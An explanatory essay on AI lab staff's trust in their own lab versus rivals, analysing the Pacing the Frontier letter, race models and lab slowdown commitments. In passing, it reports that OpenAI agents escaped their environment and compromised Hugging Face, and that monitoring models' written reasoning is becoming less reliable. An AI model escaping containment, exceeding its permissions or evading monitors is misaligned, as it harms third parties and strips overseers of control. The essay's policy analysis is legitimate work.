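# Why AI lab staff trust their own lab to move fast and want rivals slowed

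## What does it mean to trust your own lab and distrust its rivals?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable AI models. Many of their staff keep building the technology even though they think it could end in catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on model training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, offered an explanation when he resigned in September 2026. In a post quoted in Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he wrote that Anthropic staff understand the stakes, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

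Coxon meant this as a criticism of his employer, but Anthropic gives nearly the same reasoning in its own defence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes Anthropic's position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the front than developers who care less about safety. Coxon and the company therefore more or less agree on what Anthropic staff think, but disagree about whether the staff are right.

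### Why people who build AI are afraid of it

A lab makes a model by repeating a simple mathematical adjustment an enormous number of times on very large computers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Nobody can fully describe how the finished model works, and the largest training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

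That makes it hard to align an AI system, that is, to make it reliably pursue what its developers intend. Developers can reward a model for behaving well in the situations they train it on, but they also need it to behave well in situations they did not foresee, including ones where it believes nobody is watching. Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of when good behaviour in training carries over to those situations.

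It has already failed to carry over in at least one case. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that act on their own over many steps, escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Pachocki, the agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.

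Many staff are more afraid of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Capability could then grow faster than anyone can check it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. City AM reported in *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* that he thinks the risk from current models is low. He worries that recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

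People are still part of that process. Fortune (2026) reported that people set OpenAI's research priorities and that, by the company's own figures, more than half of the successful research tasks that took its agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Pachocki nonetheless has a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement.

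Lab staff share their fear of AI with others in their field. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

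### Why the pace matters for safety

Pachocki thinks capability could grow faster than safety work, leaving labs running systems they cannot align or monitor. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down. On this view, extra time is valuable because safety researchers could use it to catch up.

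Slowing down may also be more useful now than it used to be. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a letter in which lab employees asked for tools to pace AI. It also quotes a commenter, Nick, who once thought slowing down was pointless. In his opinion, a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would have changed nothing. He thinks an extra six months now "might decide how this goes", because AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much quicker.

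Safety can also be a reason to move fast. The strongest argument Pachocki sees for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them to secure computer systems and protect against rogue agents. He adds that safety methods have tended to come from general progress. For example, researchers could monitor written-out reasoning only after they had built models that reason. So two people who care only about safety can still disagree about pace. In September 2026, Pachocki himself judged that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

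### Four views about pace

A pace preference is a person's view of how fast AI development should go at their own lab, at rival labs, or everywhere. Four such preferences are worth distinguishing.

- Everyone faster. Accelerationists want AI's benefits as soon as possible; an OpenAI employee who signed the letter took care to tell "accelerationist followers" that they were still on the same side against death and disease.
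- Everyone slower together. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed, reasons that nobody is willing to stop alone, and so "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".
- My lab slower, whatever others do. Pachocki promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".
- My lab fast, rivals slower. An engineer might work long hours to keep their own lab in front while hoping that regulators hold back a competitor they consider reckless.

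The puzzle in Coxon's sentence is about people who want their own lab to move fast and its rivals to slow down. Askell and colleagues don't ask anyone else to slow down when they describe Anthropic's bet. But the bet only makes sense if it matters which developer is ahead, and anyone who believes that has a reason to want the less careful developers further behind.

A person can think that all labs should ideally slow down together and still work to keep their own lab ahead. Near the end of the constitution, Askell and colleagues write that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic develops AI anyway because it does not operate in such a civilisation. Pachocki similarly says that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because he and his colleagues think that is the only way to stay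 at the frontier, but in the same passage he denies that greatly accelerating the research is the right thing for the field to do collectively.

Their employers talk the same way. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026. Huamani and Chan pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that any of them could in theory slow work on its own models at any time, but competition, the pursuit of profit and a White House anxious about China all discourage this.

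This need not be hypocrisy. A government can sincerely want a disarmament treaty and still refuse to disarm alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse.

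But the prisoner's dilemma doesn't fully describe the situation, because its players don't need a low opinion of each other. A lab's staff could think a rival was just as careful as they were and still keep racing, because slowing down alone would lose them customers and investors without making the world much safer. Coxon says his colleagues also believe it would be worse if somebody else got there first. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, cited both commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors when he explained why companies keep building.

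Suppose governments offered a deal that slowed every lab equally and was enforced by inspections. Someone who races only because others race should take it gladly. Someone who thinks their own lab has to arrive first might hesitate, particularly if the deal gave rivals time to catch up, and would prefer tighter limits on the others. Support for a general slowdown therefore doesn't show which view a person holds unless we also know what terms they would accept.

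### Self-trust and the trust gap

Self-trust is confidence in the safety and judgement of oneself or one's own organisation. The trust gap is a comparison. It is the risk a person assigns to a rival building advanced AI first, minus the risk they assign to their own lab doing so:

trust gap = risk if a rival is first − risk if my lab is first

Suppose an employee puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if a rival wins and 20% if their own lab wins. Their trust gap is 10 percentage points. A 20% chance of catastrophe is dreadful, but the gap still gives them a reason to want their employer in front. Hubinger's public remarks show how fear and loyalty can go together. He says that Anthropic is "trying its best" but is not clearly on track to solve the central problem. He gives no figure for the risk if another lab won, so his own trust gap, if he has one, is unknown.

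Staff can overestimate the difference between their own lab and its rivals by thinking too well of their own or too badly of the others. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that there is sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, staff who judged Anthropic's own safety work accurately could still distrust its rivals too much.

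It also matters which rival a person has in mind. A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What's your view on "why doesn't OpenAI slow down work on capabilities"*, separated the fear that DeepMind would build advanced AI unsafely from the fear that some group nobody yet knew about would. Evidence can bear on a view of DeepMind, but it is much harder to see what would change anyone's mind about a lab that may not exist. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has made the argument about countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

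Few people publish a number for their trust gap, but where they agree to work may reveal it. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, says that dozens of people at Anthropic work on making models more capable but would not do the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin is a critic who thinks these people are making a mistake, and "dozens" is a rough figure. If the description is accurate, their trust gap is large enough to determine whether they find a job acceptable.

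If staff at two labs each believe the other lab is more dangerous, at least one group is wrong, even if both are sincere.

### Bias, lying and beliefs that happen to pay

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. An employee might look for flaws in a rival's safety report and for good intentions in their own lab's report, and end up convinced that their lab is the careful one.

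Lying is different, because a liar does not believe what they say. Outsiders often suspect the labs of something like this. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, answered the labs' warnings by pointing to technology companies' history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he cited OpenAI's efforts against state proposals for mandatory audits. That is a reasonable ground for doubting a company's public position, but weaker evidence about what individual researchers believe. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public, and one would expect the reverse if the fear were a marketing device. His account covers only the fear, though, and staff could be sincere in it and still misjudge how their lab compares with the others.

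A belief can be profitable without being biased. A vaccine researcher who thinks that vaccines save lives earns a living from that belief, and it is true. A belief is biased if it depends on the reward, so that it would tend to change if the money and status went away but the evidence stayed the same. People are badly placed to test themselves for this, because motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning to the person doing it. A motivated reasoner can also be right by luck, so showing that staff are biased would not show that their lab is no safer than its rivals.

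### Four possible explanations

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the labs have several motives for building what they fear, according to the record on openparliament.ca. These included the thought that "If we don't do it, somebody else will" and the desire to make a lot of money. The narrower question of why staff trust their own lab over its rivals has four main candidate answers.

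- Stakes: staff hold equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in their employer, and their careers and standing rise with the lab, which gives them a conflict of interest.
- Selection: people who already think a lab is the responsible one are likelier to join it and stay, as Coxon did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety.
- In-group trust: people tend to trust members of their own group more than otherwise similar outsiders, whether or not money is involved.
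- Better information: staff see their own lab's safety work and know the people who do it, so their confidence may simply reflect what they have learned.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person, and how much the person's opinion is worth depends on which ones do. The evidence for each should also differ. If financial stakes explain the trust gap, opinions should change when a person's holdings do. If selection explains it, staff should have held their opinions before they joined. If in-group trust explains it, the gap should appear even among people with nothing to gain. If better information explains it, outsiders who get the same access should reach the same view.

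Most staff would presumably say that they trust their own lab more because they have better information about it. But the trust gap is a difference between two risks, their own lab's and a rival's, and working at a lab teaches them much less about the rival's because they mostly can't see its unpublished results and internal arguments. People who have worked at more than one lab are better placed to compare. Coxon is one of them, and he concluded that neither company was acting responsibly.

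## What do lab staff say about how fast AI should go?

More than a thousand lab employees have signed Pacing the Frontier, a public request about the pace of AI published on 28 July 2026. They asked for a way to slow AI down but left open whether anyone should use it, so even with that many signatures, the request is limited evidence of how fast staff want AI to go.

### What the letter asked for

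The signatories' only request was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI capabilities could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow all frontier development at once.

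The request did not require any lab to change its work immediately. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that the signatories wanted the option to pace AI later, in case the people building it could not keep up. They did not say what tools this would involve. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the labs as wanting neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Lauren Deason, who works on evaluations at Meta, signed but commented that pacing needed a much clearer definition.

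Many of the signatories are lab leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Meta AI's chief scientist; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

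Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. OpenAI said AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to a need for such tools. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording.

Staff at those two companies were publicly agreeing with their employers, and they addressed their request to Washington. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post about the letter thought this would make it ineffective, because employees' letters work when they put pressure on management.

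### How many staff signed

Late on the first day, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub copied the list of names (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous, and nearly half of them worked at Anthropic. The total had reached 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Mowshowitz also reproduces a calculation by the researcher Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures from each company that evening by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for it.

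| Company | Signatures in akrolsmir's copy | Signatures counted by Trask | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn's staff counts are based on who claims to work at a company, so they can include people who have left and will miss anyone without a profile. The Google share may also mix two groups. Trask labels his staff figure of 10,219 "Google / DeepMind", and it is far below Google's whole workforce, yet the signatories include a security executive at Google Cloud and many software engineers who may have nothing to do with DeepMind. If he divided signatures from all of Google by the staff of one part of it, 1.9% is too high for that part.

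Self-selection matters more than the arithmetic. People chose whether to sign, and the 90% of Anthropic's staff who didn't could be opposed, indifferent, nervous or away. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the best-known names signed. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI may partly reflect how worried their staff are, but people also sign more readily when their boss has signed first, and Anthropic's chief executive signed while OpenAI's is not among the signatories.

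### Why people who disagree could all sign

Someone who badly wants AI to slow down has an obvious reason to sign the request, because a slowdown needs mechanisms that don't exist yet and take time to build. But someone who wants their own lab to stay ahead could sign just as sincerely. The request put no immediate burden on their lab, it covered rivals too, and the signatories hadn't settled the terms. A rule that slowed every lab in proportion would keep the leader ahead, while a fixed ceiling on capability would let the others catch up.

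The terms could also favour particular labs. Mowshowitz passes on advice from Tim Fist, a policy researcher, to avoid disadvantaging labs that take safety seriously. That sounds sensible, but staff at every lab may expect it to protect their own employer.

People who know the signatories describe them differently. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the many signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who signed the letter, wrote about six weeks later that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the letter. Each was describing people he knew, and both could be right about them.

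Seventy signatories left public comments, which support both descriptions. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, feared every path he could see without a "near-future negotiated slowdown". Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw nothing to lose from a collective slowdown. His colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down in case it became so. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly handled attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

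Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, came closest to wanting his own side to move fast and its rivals to be held back, but the side he meant was his country rather than his lab. He supported tools for pacing, but wrote that the United States should keep its edge and avoid slowing down while its competitors advance. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thought that American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat.

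None of the 70 commenters claimed their own lab was more careful than another. One, Swante Scholz of Google, worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. This is some evidence against the idea that lab staff are preoccupied with their rivals' failings. But I would not be surprised if the commenters were just being polite, since staff from rival labs were signing the same letter.

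### The argument over the wording

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the race to superintelligence halted, went through the letter clause by clause and found it far too mild. The signatories began by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed at once if its engineers disagreed like that. He also complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while signatories might mean machines that replace humanity. He would have asked for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

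Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too soft and preferred Soares's version of the request. He still thought the organisers had chosen well, because the word "stop" would have lost them a lot of signatures. The wording was deliberately vague so that people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks were or whether the time to slow down had come. Soares was glad the letter existed and called it progress.

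Mowshowitz's defence seems right as politics. But wording that lets people with different views sign also hides which view each of them holds, so the signatures are an awkward guide to what staff think.

An earlier and more strongly worded letter, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, compared with the thousand or more who later signed Pacing the Frontier. The comparison is imperfect because nine months of rapid progress and the attack on Hugging Face came in between, and two of the labs had endorsed Pacing the Frontier. But it fits the idea that many staff want the ability to slow down and far fewer will publicly support a ban.

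### Joe Carlsmith's case for building it anyway

Individual staff have said more than was in the letter. When Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who helps to design Claude's character, joined Anthropic in November 2025, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He also thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it.

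Carlsmith did not think the ordinary benefits of advanced AI, such as medicine and economic growth, could justify that risk. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else might build it anyway, and he added that people can abuse this argument, for instance when they mostly want to be part of the action. He did not think it followed that Anthropic should shut down alone. But he could imagine a time when it should drop out of the race, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

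He was also unusually open about comparing labs. He felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have at some of its competitors, because he thought better of its attitude to safety. This is a trust gap, though he didn't quantify it. It did not make him want Anthropic to go as fast as possible, and he supported global restraint on all labs, including his own.

Carlsmith set out his views on pace in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), the essay he referred readers to when he signed the letter. He argues for "building the brakes" and tries to work out how long a slowdown would be worthwhile if it could be perfectly enforced. Delay has a downside, since safe superintelligence might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if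 superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

Real slowdowns would not be perfectly enforced. He worries that an international slowdown could concentrate power in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and he thinks these dangers could sometimes outweigh the gain in safety.

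The same essay gives an example of how a trust gap can lead to racing. Two countries are trying to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if yours gets there first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the other country is rushing, you have a reason to rush too, because that lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and you would probably prefer the world that resulted. But if the other country is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

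In this example, each side would go slowly if it expected the other to do the same, so the game is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Whether a person wants to race then depends on what they expect their rivals to do. Carlsmith accepts that the example fails if a rival does not believe in the danger and would rush regardless.

He also discusses safety as a reason to be ahead, separate from winning. A lab with a lead can "burn" it by slowing down to work on safety until the others catch up. But it can slow down only for as long as the lead lasts, which might not be long if every lab is racing to get ahead.

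### Fear among safety staff and their managers

When Coxon resigned, three of his colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed his description of how afraid people there are. Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% in his reply to Coxon, where he also admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction within the next few years. Fortune (2026) reported that Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

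Hubinger's number was a personal estimate. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that it was not a company forecast, and that many serious researchers would give a far lower figure. The estimate also isn't directly about pace, and Hubinger's signature on Pacing the Frontier isn't enough to tell what he wants.

Marks said that one reason labs carry on is fear of less responsible competitors. He was describing developers as a whole, not only Anthropic, and this is about as close as any current employee has come to describing the trust gap as a general pattern. He also described what plan there is, which is to make AI systems good enough at alignment that they can align their successors better than people can align today's systems.

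Marks also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," but he gave no figures. If he is right, the people with the most influence over a lab's speed are also the most worried, which suggests that fear alone may not slow a lab down. Senior staff may be more worried because they have seen unreleased models for longer and know more, or they may have entered the field early because they were already worried.

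*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of talking up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour established companies. But its reporters spoke to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly spooked. The fear probably isn't invented, then, but this doesn't show whether these people would accept a slowdown that hurt their own lab.

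Some senior staff expect their labs to slow down. Pachocki said he expected developers to do so voluntarily (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI had already paused some of its model training after the attack on Hugging Face, so a lab can evidently stop for a while after a serious incident, but it is much less clear that one would stop for long to prevent an incident.

### What surveys and interviews add

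Everyone quoted so far chose to speak. A few researchers have tried approaching staff directly, which can reach people who would never post about their fears.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

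The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Lab researchers also said they regularly discussed the prospect at work. One said they had been "impressed so far" that leaders raised the dangers themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics described pressure not to raise such ideas, and one said that doing so could get a person derided as a crackpot.

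Somebody who expects AI to start improving itself soon has much more reason to care which lab is ahead, and more reason to want development slowed, than somebody who thinks it is decades away. We can't tell from the interviews who is right. Lab staff see the newest systems, but several participants mentioned that people who believe it will happen soon tend to join labs, and sceptics pointed out that labs have investors to impress.

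Interviewees disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One lab researcher thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was following the rules. Another thought any fixed threshold might look silly in hindsight and hold back useful progress. Almost all interviewees preferred measures that would make the labs more transparent. Less than a year later, over a thousand lab employees asked for tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. Those tools would presumably face the same verification problem.

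Field and colleagues did not choose their sample at random, and about six in seven of the 182 people they invited did not take part. Only seven participants were current lab researchers, which is too few to show what most lab staff think, let alone to compare labs.

An earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked 111 AI professionals how soon they wanted AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Most safety researchers wanted it "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and some wanted rapid development. But industry respondents made up only about 16% of the sample, fewer than 20 people, and "industry" covers any company that employs AI engineers, such as a bank with an AI team.

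Neither study reports asking staff to compare the risk from their own lab with the risk from its rivals. The claim that lab staff trust their own lab more therefore rests on what Marks says about developers in general, Coxon about his former colleagues, and Carlsmith about himself. They may well be describing a common view, but nobody has measured how common it is. An anonymous survey could easily do so by asking staff at each lab how likely a catastrophe would be if their own lab built superintelligence first, and how likely if each other lab did.

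## When does trusting your own lab more justify going faster?

Staff who think a rival is more dangerous than their own lab have a reason to want to beat it. But hurrying leaves everyone less time to make AI safe, so whichever lab wins is more likely to cause a catastrophe. A simple model with two labs shows how much more staff must trust their own lab than the rival before speeding up is worthwhile.

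### A model with two labs

Suppose you work at one of the labs. Let p be the chance that your lab builds advanced AI first, a the chance of catastrophe if it does, and b the chance of catastrophe if the rival gets there first. Then:

total risk = pa + (1 − p)b

Now your lab speeds up. This raises its chance of being first by D and lowers the rival's by the same amount. The haste also adds e to the risk, whoever wins:

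new total risk = (p + D)a + (1 − p − D)b + e

Subtracting the old total from the new one leaves e − D(b − a). So speeding up lowers the total risk only if:

D(b − a) > e

The term b − a is the trust gap. If your lab has a 40% chance of being first, a is 15% and b is 35%, the total risk is 27%. Suppose speeding up raises your lab's chance of being first by 10 percentage points and adds 1 point of risk. The total then falls to 26%, so speeding up is justified.

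But suppose you think too well of your colleagues, and a is really 30%. Then speeding up raises the risk from 33% to 33.5%. You would be right that your lab is safer than the rival but wrong to go faster, because the true gap is only 5 points and the break-even gap, e/D, is 10 points. If speeding up gained your lab only 2 points instead of 10, the break-even gap would be 50 points.

Only the difference between the two labs' risks matters here, not how high the risks are. Somebody who puts them at 2% and 22% should make the same choice as somebody who puts them at 60% and 80%, provided they agree about D and e.

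In the model, slowing a rival improves your lab's position without adding haste, so it lowers the risk whenever the trust gap is above zero. Speeding up your own lab lowers the risk only when the gap is above e/D. Although the two wishes tend to go together, a person with a small trust gap should therefore want rivals slowed but should not want their own lab to hurry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has defended something like this position about countries, telling ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that worrying about a race and supporting limits on chip exports to China "aren't really opposed".

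Labs use the same reasoning to explain why they won't slow down alone, since slowing down gives up D to save e. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This amounts to claiming that D(b − a) is larger than e. That may be true, but Anthropic doesn't estimate either quantity there, and doing so would be hard. The policy also says that the situation has not arisen yet.

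### When the rival's staff think the same

The rival's staff can do this calculation too. If they have the mirror image of your opinion, and put the risk at 15% if their lab is first and 35% if yours is, they will also conclude that they should speed up. If both labs do, the gains in position cancel but the extra risks add up, so by your own figures the total risk rises from 27% to 29%.

| Who speeds up | Total risk by your figures | Total risk by the rival's figures |
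|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 27% | 23% |
| Your lab only | 26% | 26% |
| The rival only | 30% | 22% |
| Both labs | 29% | 25% |

You think the world is 1 point safer if your lab speeds up, whatever the rival does, and the rival's staff think the same about their lab. Yet both groups agree that it would be better if neither lab sped up. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though everyone involved wants only to prevent a catastrophe.

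Your trust gap is b − a and the rival's is a − b, so if one is +20 points, the other must be −20. You and the rival therefore can't both be right to trust your own lab more, unless you mean different things by catastrophe. If each group counts the other's victory as a disaster in itself, perhaps because of who would then hold power, they can disagree without either being wrong about the technology. But then they are comparing how much they like the winners as well as how safe the winners are.

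The calculation for one lab also assumes that the rival will not react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object to the case for racing partly on these grounds, since racing makes opponents more likely to race. Let q be the increase in the chance that the rival speeds up because you did. The break-even gap then becomes:

(e/D) × (1 + q)/(1 − q)

If q is one third, the break-even gap doubles from 10 points to 20, which equals your trust gap in the example. If the rival reacts any more strongly, speeding up isn't justified, even if your opinion of the two labs is right. If the rival would have gone as fast as it could anyway, q is zero and the simpler formula applies.

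There is some experimental evidence that competitors react to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a race game considered their opponent's last move when choosing between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Playing a game is very different from running a lab, but if labs behave similarly, pulling ahead of a rival could make the rival more reckless. That would increase b, and your own decision to hurry would have widened the trust gap.

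### Racing now in order to slow down later

A better argument for speed doesn't need such a large trust gap. Perhaps a careful lab should race now to build a lead, then burn it, in Carlsmith's sense, when AI becomes really dangerous.

Trusting your own lab more can justify speeding up even when a is really 30% and speeding up would otherwise add half a point of risk. Suppose speeding up gives your lab a lead it would not otherwise have, and spending that lead on safety would cut a by 4 points. Your lab now has a 50% chance of being first, so if it is certain to spend the lead whenever it wins, the total risk falls by another 2 points, which more than offsets the added half point.

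But suppose there is only a 50% chance that the lead lasts until it is needed, and a 50% chance that your lab then slows down. The reduction in risk shrinks to 50% × 50% × 50% × 4 points, or half a point, which only just offsets the risk added by haste. If either chance is lower, racing makes things worse. Your lab is certain to take on the added risk, and does so first, while the reduction comes later and only if both conditions hold.

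Hurrying to gain a lead doesn't create extra time. If a lab reaches a dangerous level of capability six months early and then waits six months, it is only back to the date when it would have arrived anyway. It has gained six months to study a more capable model and use it for safety research. That could be worth a lot, but it is not the same as six more months before anyone has such a model.

Leads are also unlikely to be long. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sets out what people could do about misaligned AI given different amounts of political will. He imagines ten years for safety work with strong international cooperation, one to three years with help from the US government, and two to nine months if a leading company relies on its own lead. A forum post, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, considers a company with a lead of one to twelve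 months and warns that using up that lead would not ensure a high degree of safety. The roadmap also assumes that such a company would be biased towards carrying on.

The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Even the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, he writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), so an international agreement is probably necessary. If he is right, a company's lead could still reduce the risk, but only modestly.

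Anthropic has promised in writing to slow down in one situation. If it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will build one soon, it promises to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" means roughly that AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has doubled the pace of progress.

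The promise applies only while Anthropic believes it has "a significant lead", so it commits the company to giving up a lead, but never to falling behind. Anthropic also has to judge how close its rivals are without seeing their unreleased models, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies.

This condition may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research on the basis of the models it expects to build, but not the ones it has already observed. That goes some way towards meeting the first half of the condition. The second half, clear evidence that nobody else is close, looks much harder to satisfy in a tight race.

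Anthropic has already weakened one promise of this kind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment, arguing that some of its promises only made sense if other developers made them too.

In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion of the change, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy tied the company to the mast. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the revision there, said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal. He had written earlier that such commitments could include escape clauses in case a less careful developer got close. His position is reasonable, since a company can learn that a rule was badly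 designed. But anyone who accepts more risk today because they expect their lab to be careful later is relying on a promise the lab can rewrite. The most likely reason to rewrite it is a close rival, which is also the situation in which racing was supposed to help.

Anthropic has also slowed down a little without waiting for anyone. It will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14 days are hopelessly inadequate and that the company should stop altogether.

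Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the two weeks his company has adopted voluntarily. Under the two-lab model, the difference could be innocent, because no lab loses its position if every lab has to wait. But we would also expect it from a company that would rather not bear the burden of caution alone. Either way, a voluntary two-week wait is weak evidence about whether a lab would give up a lead of several months.

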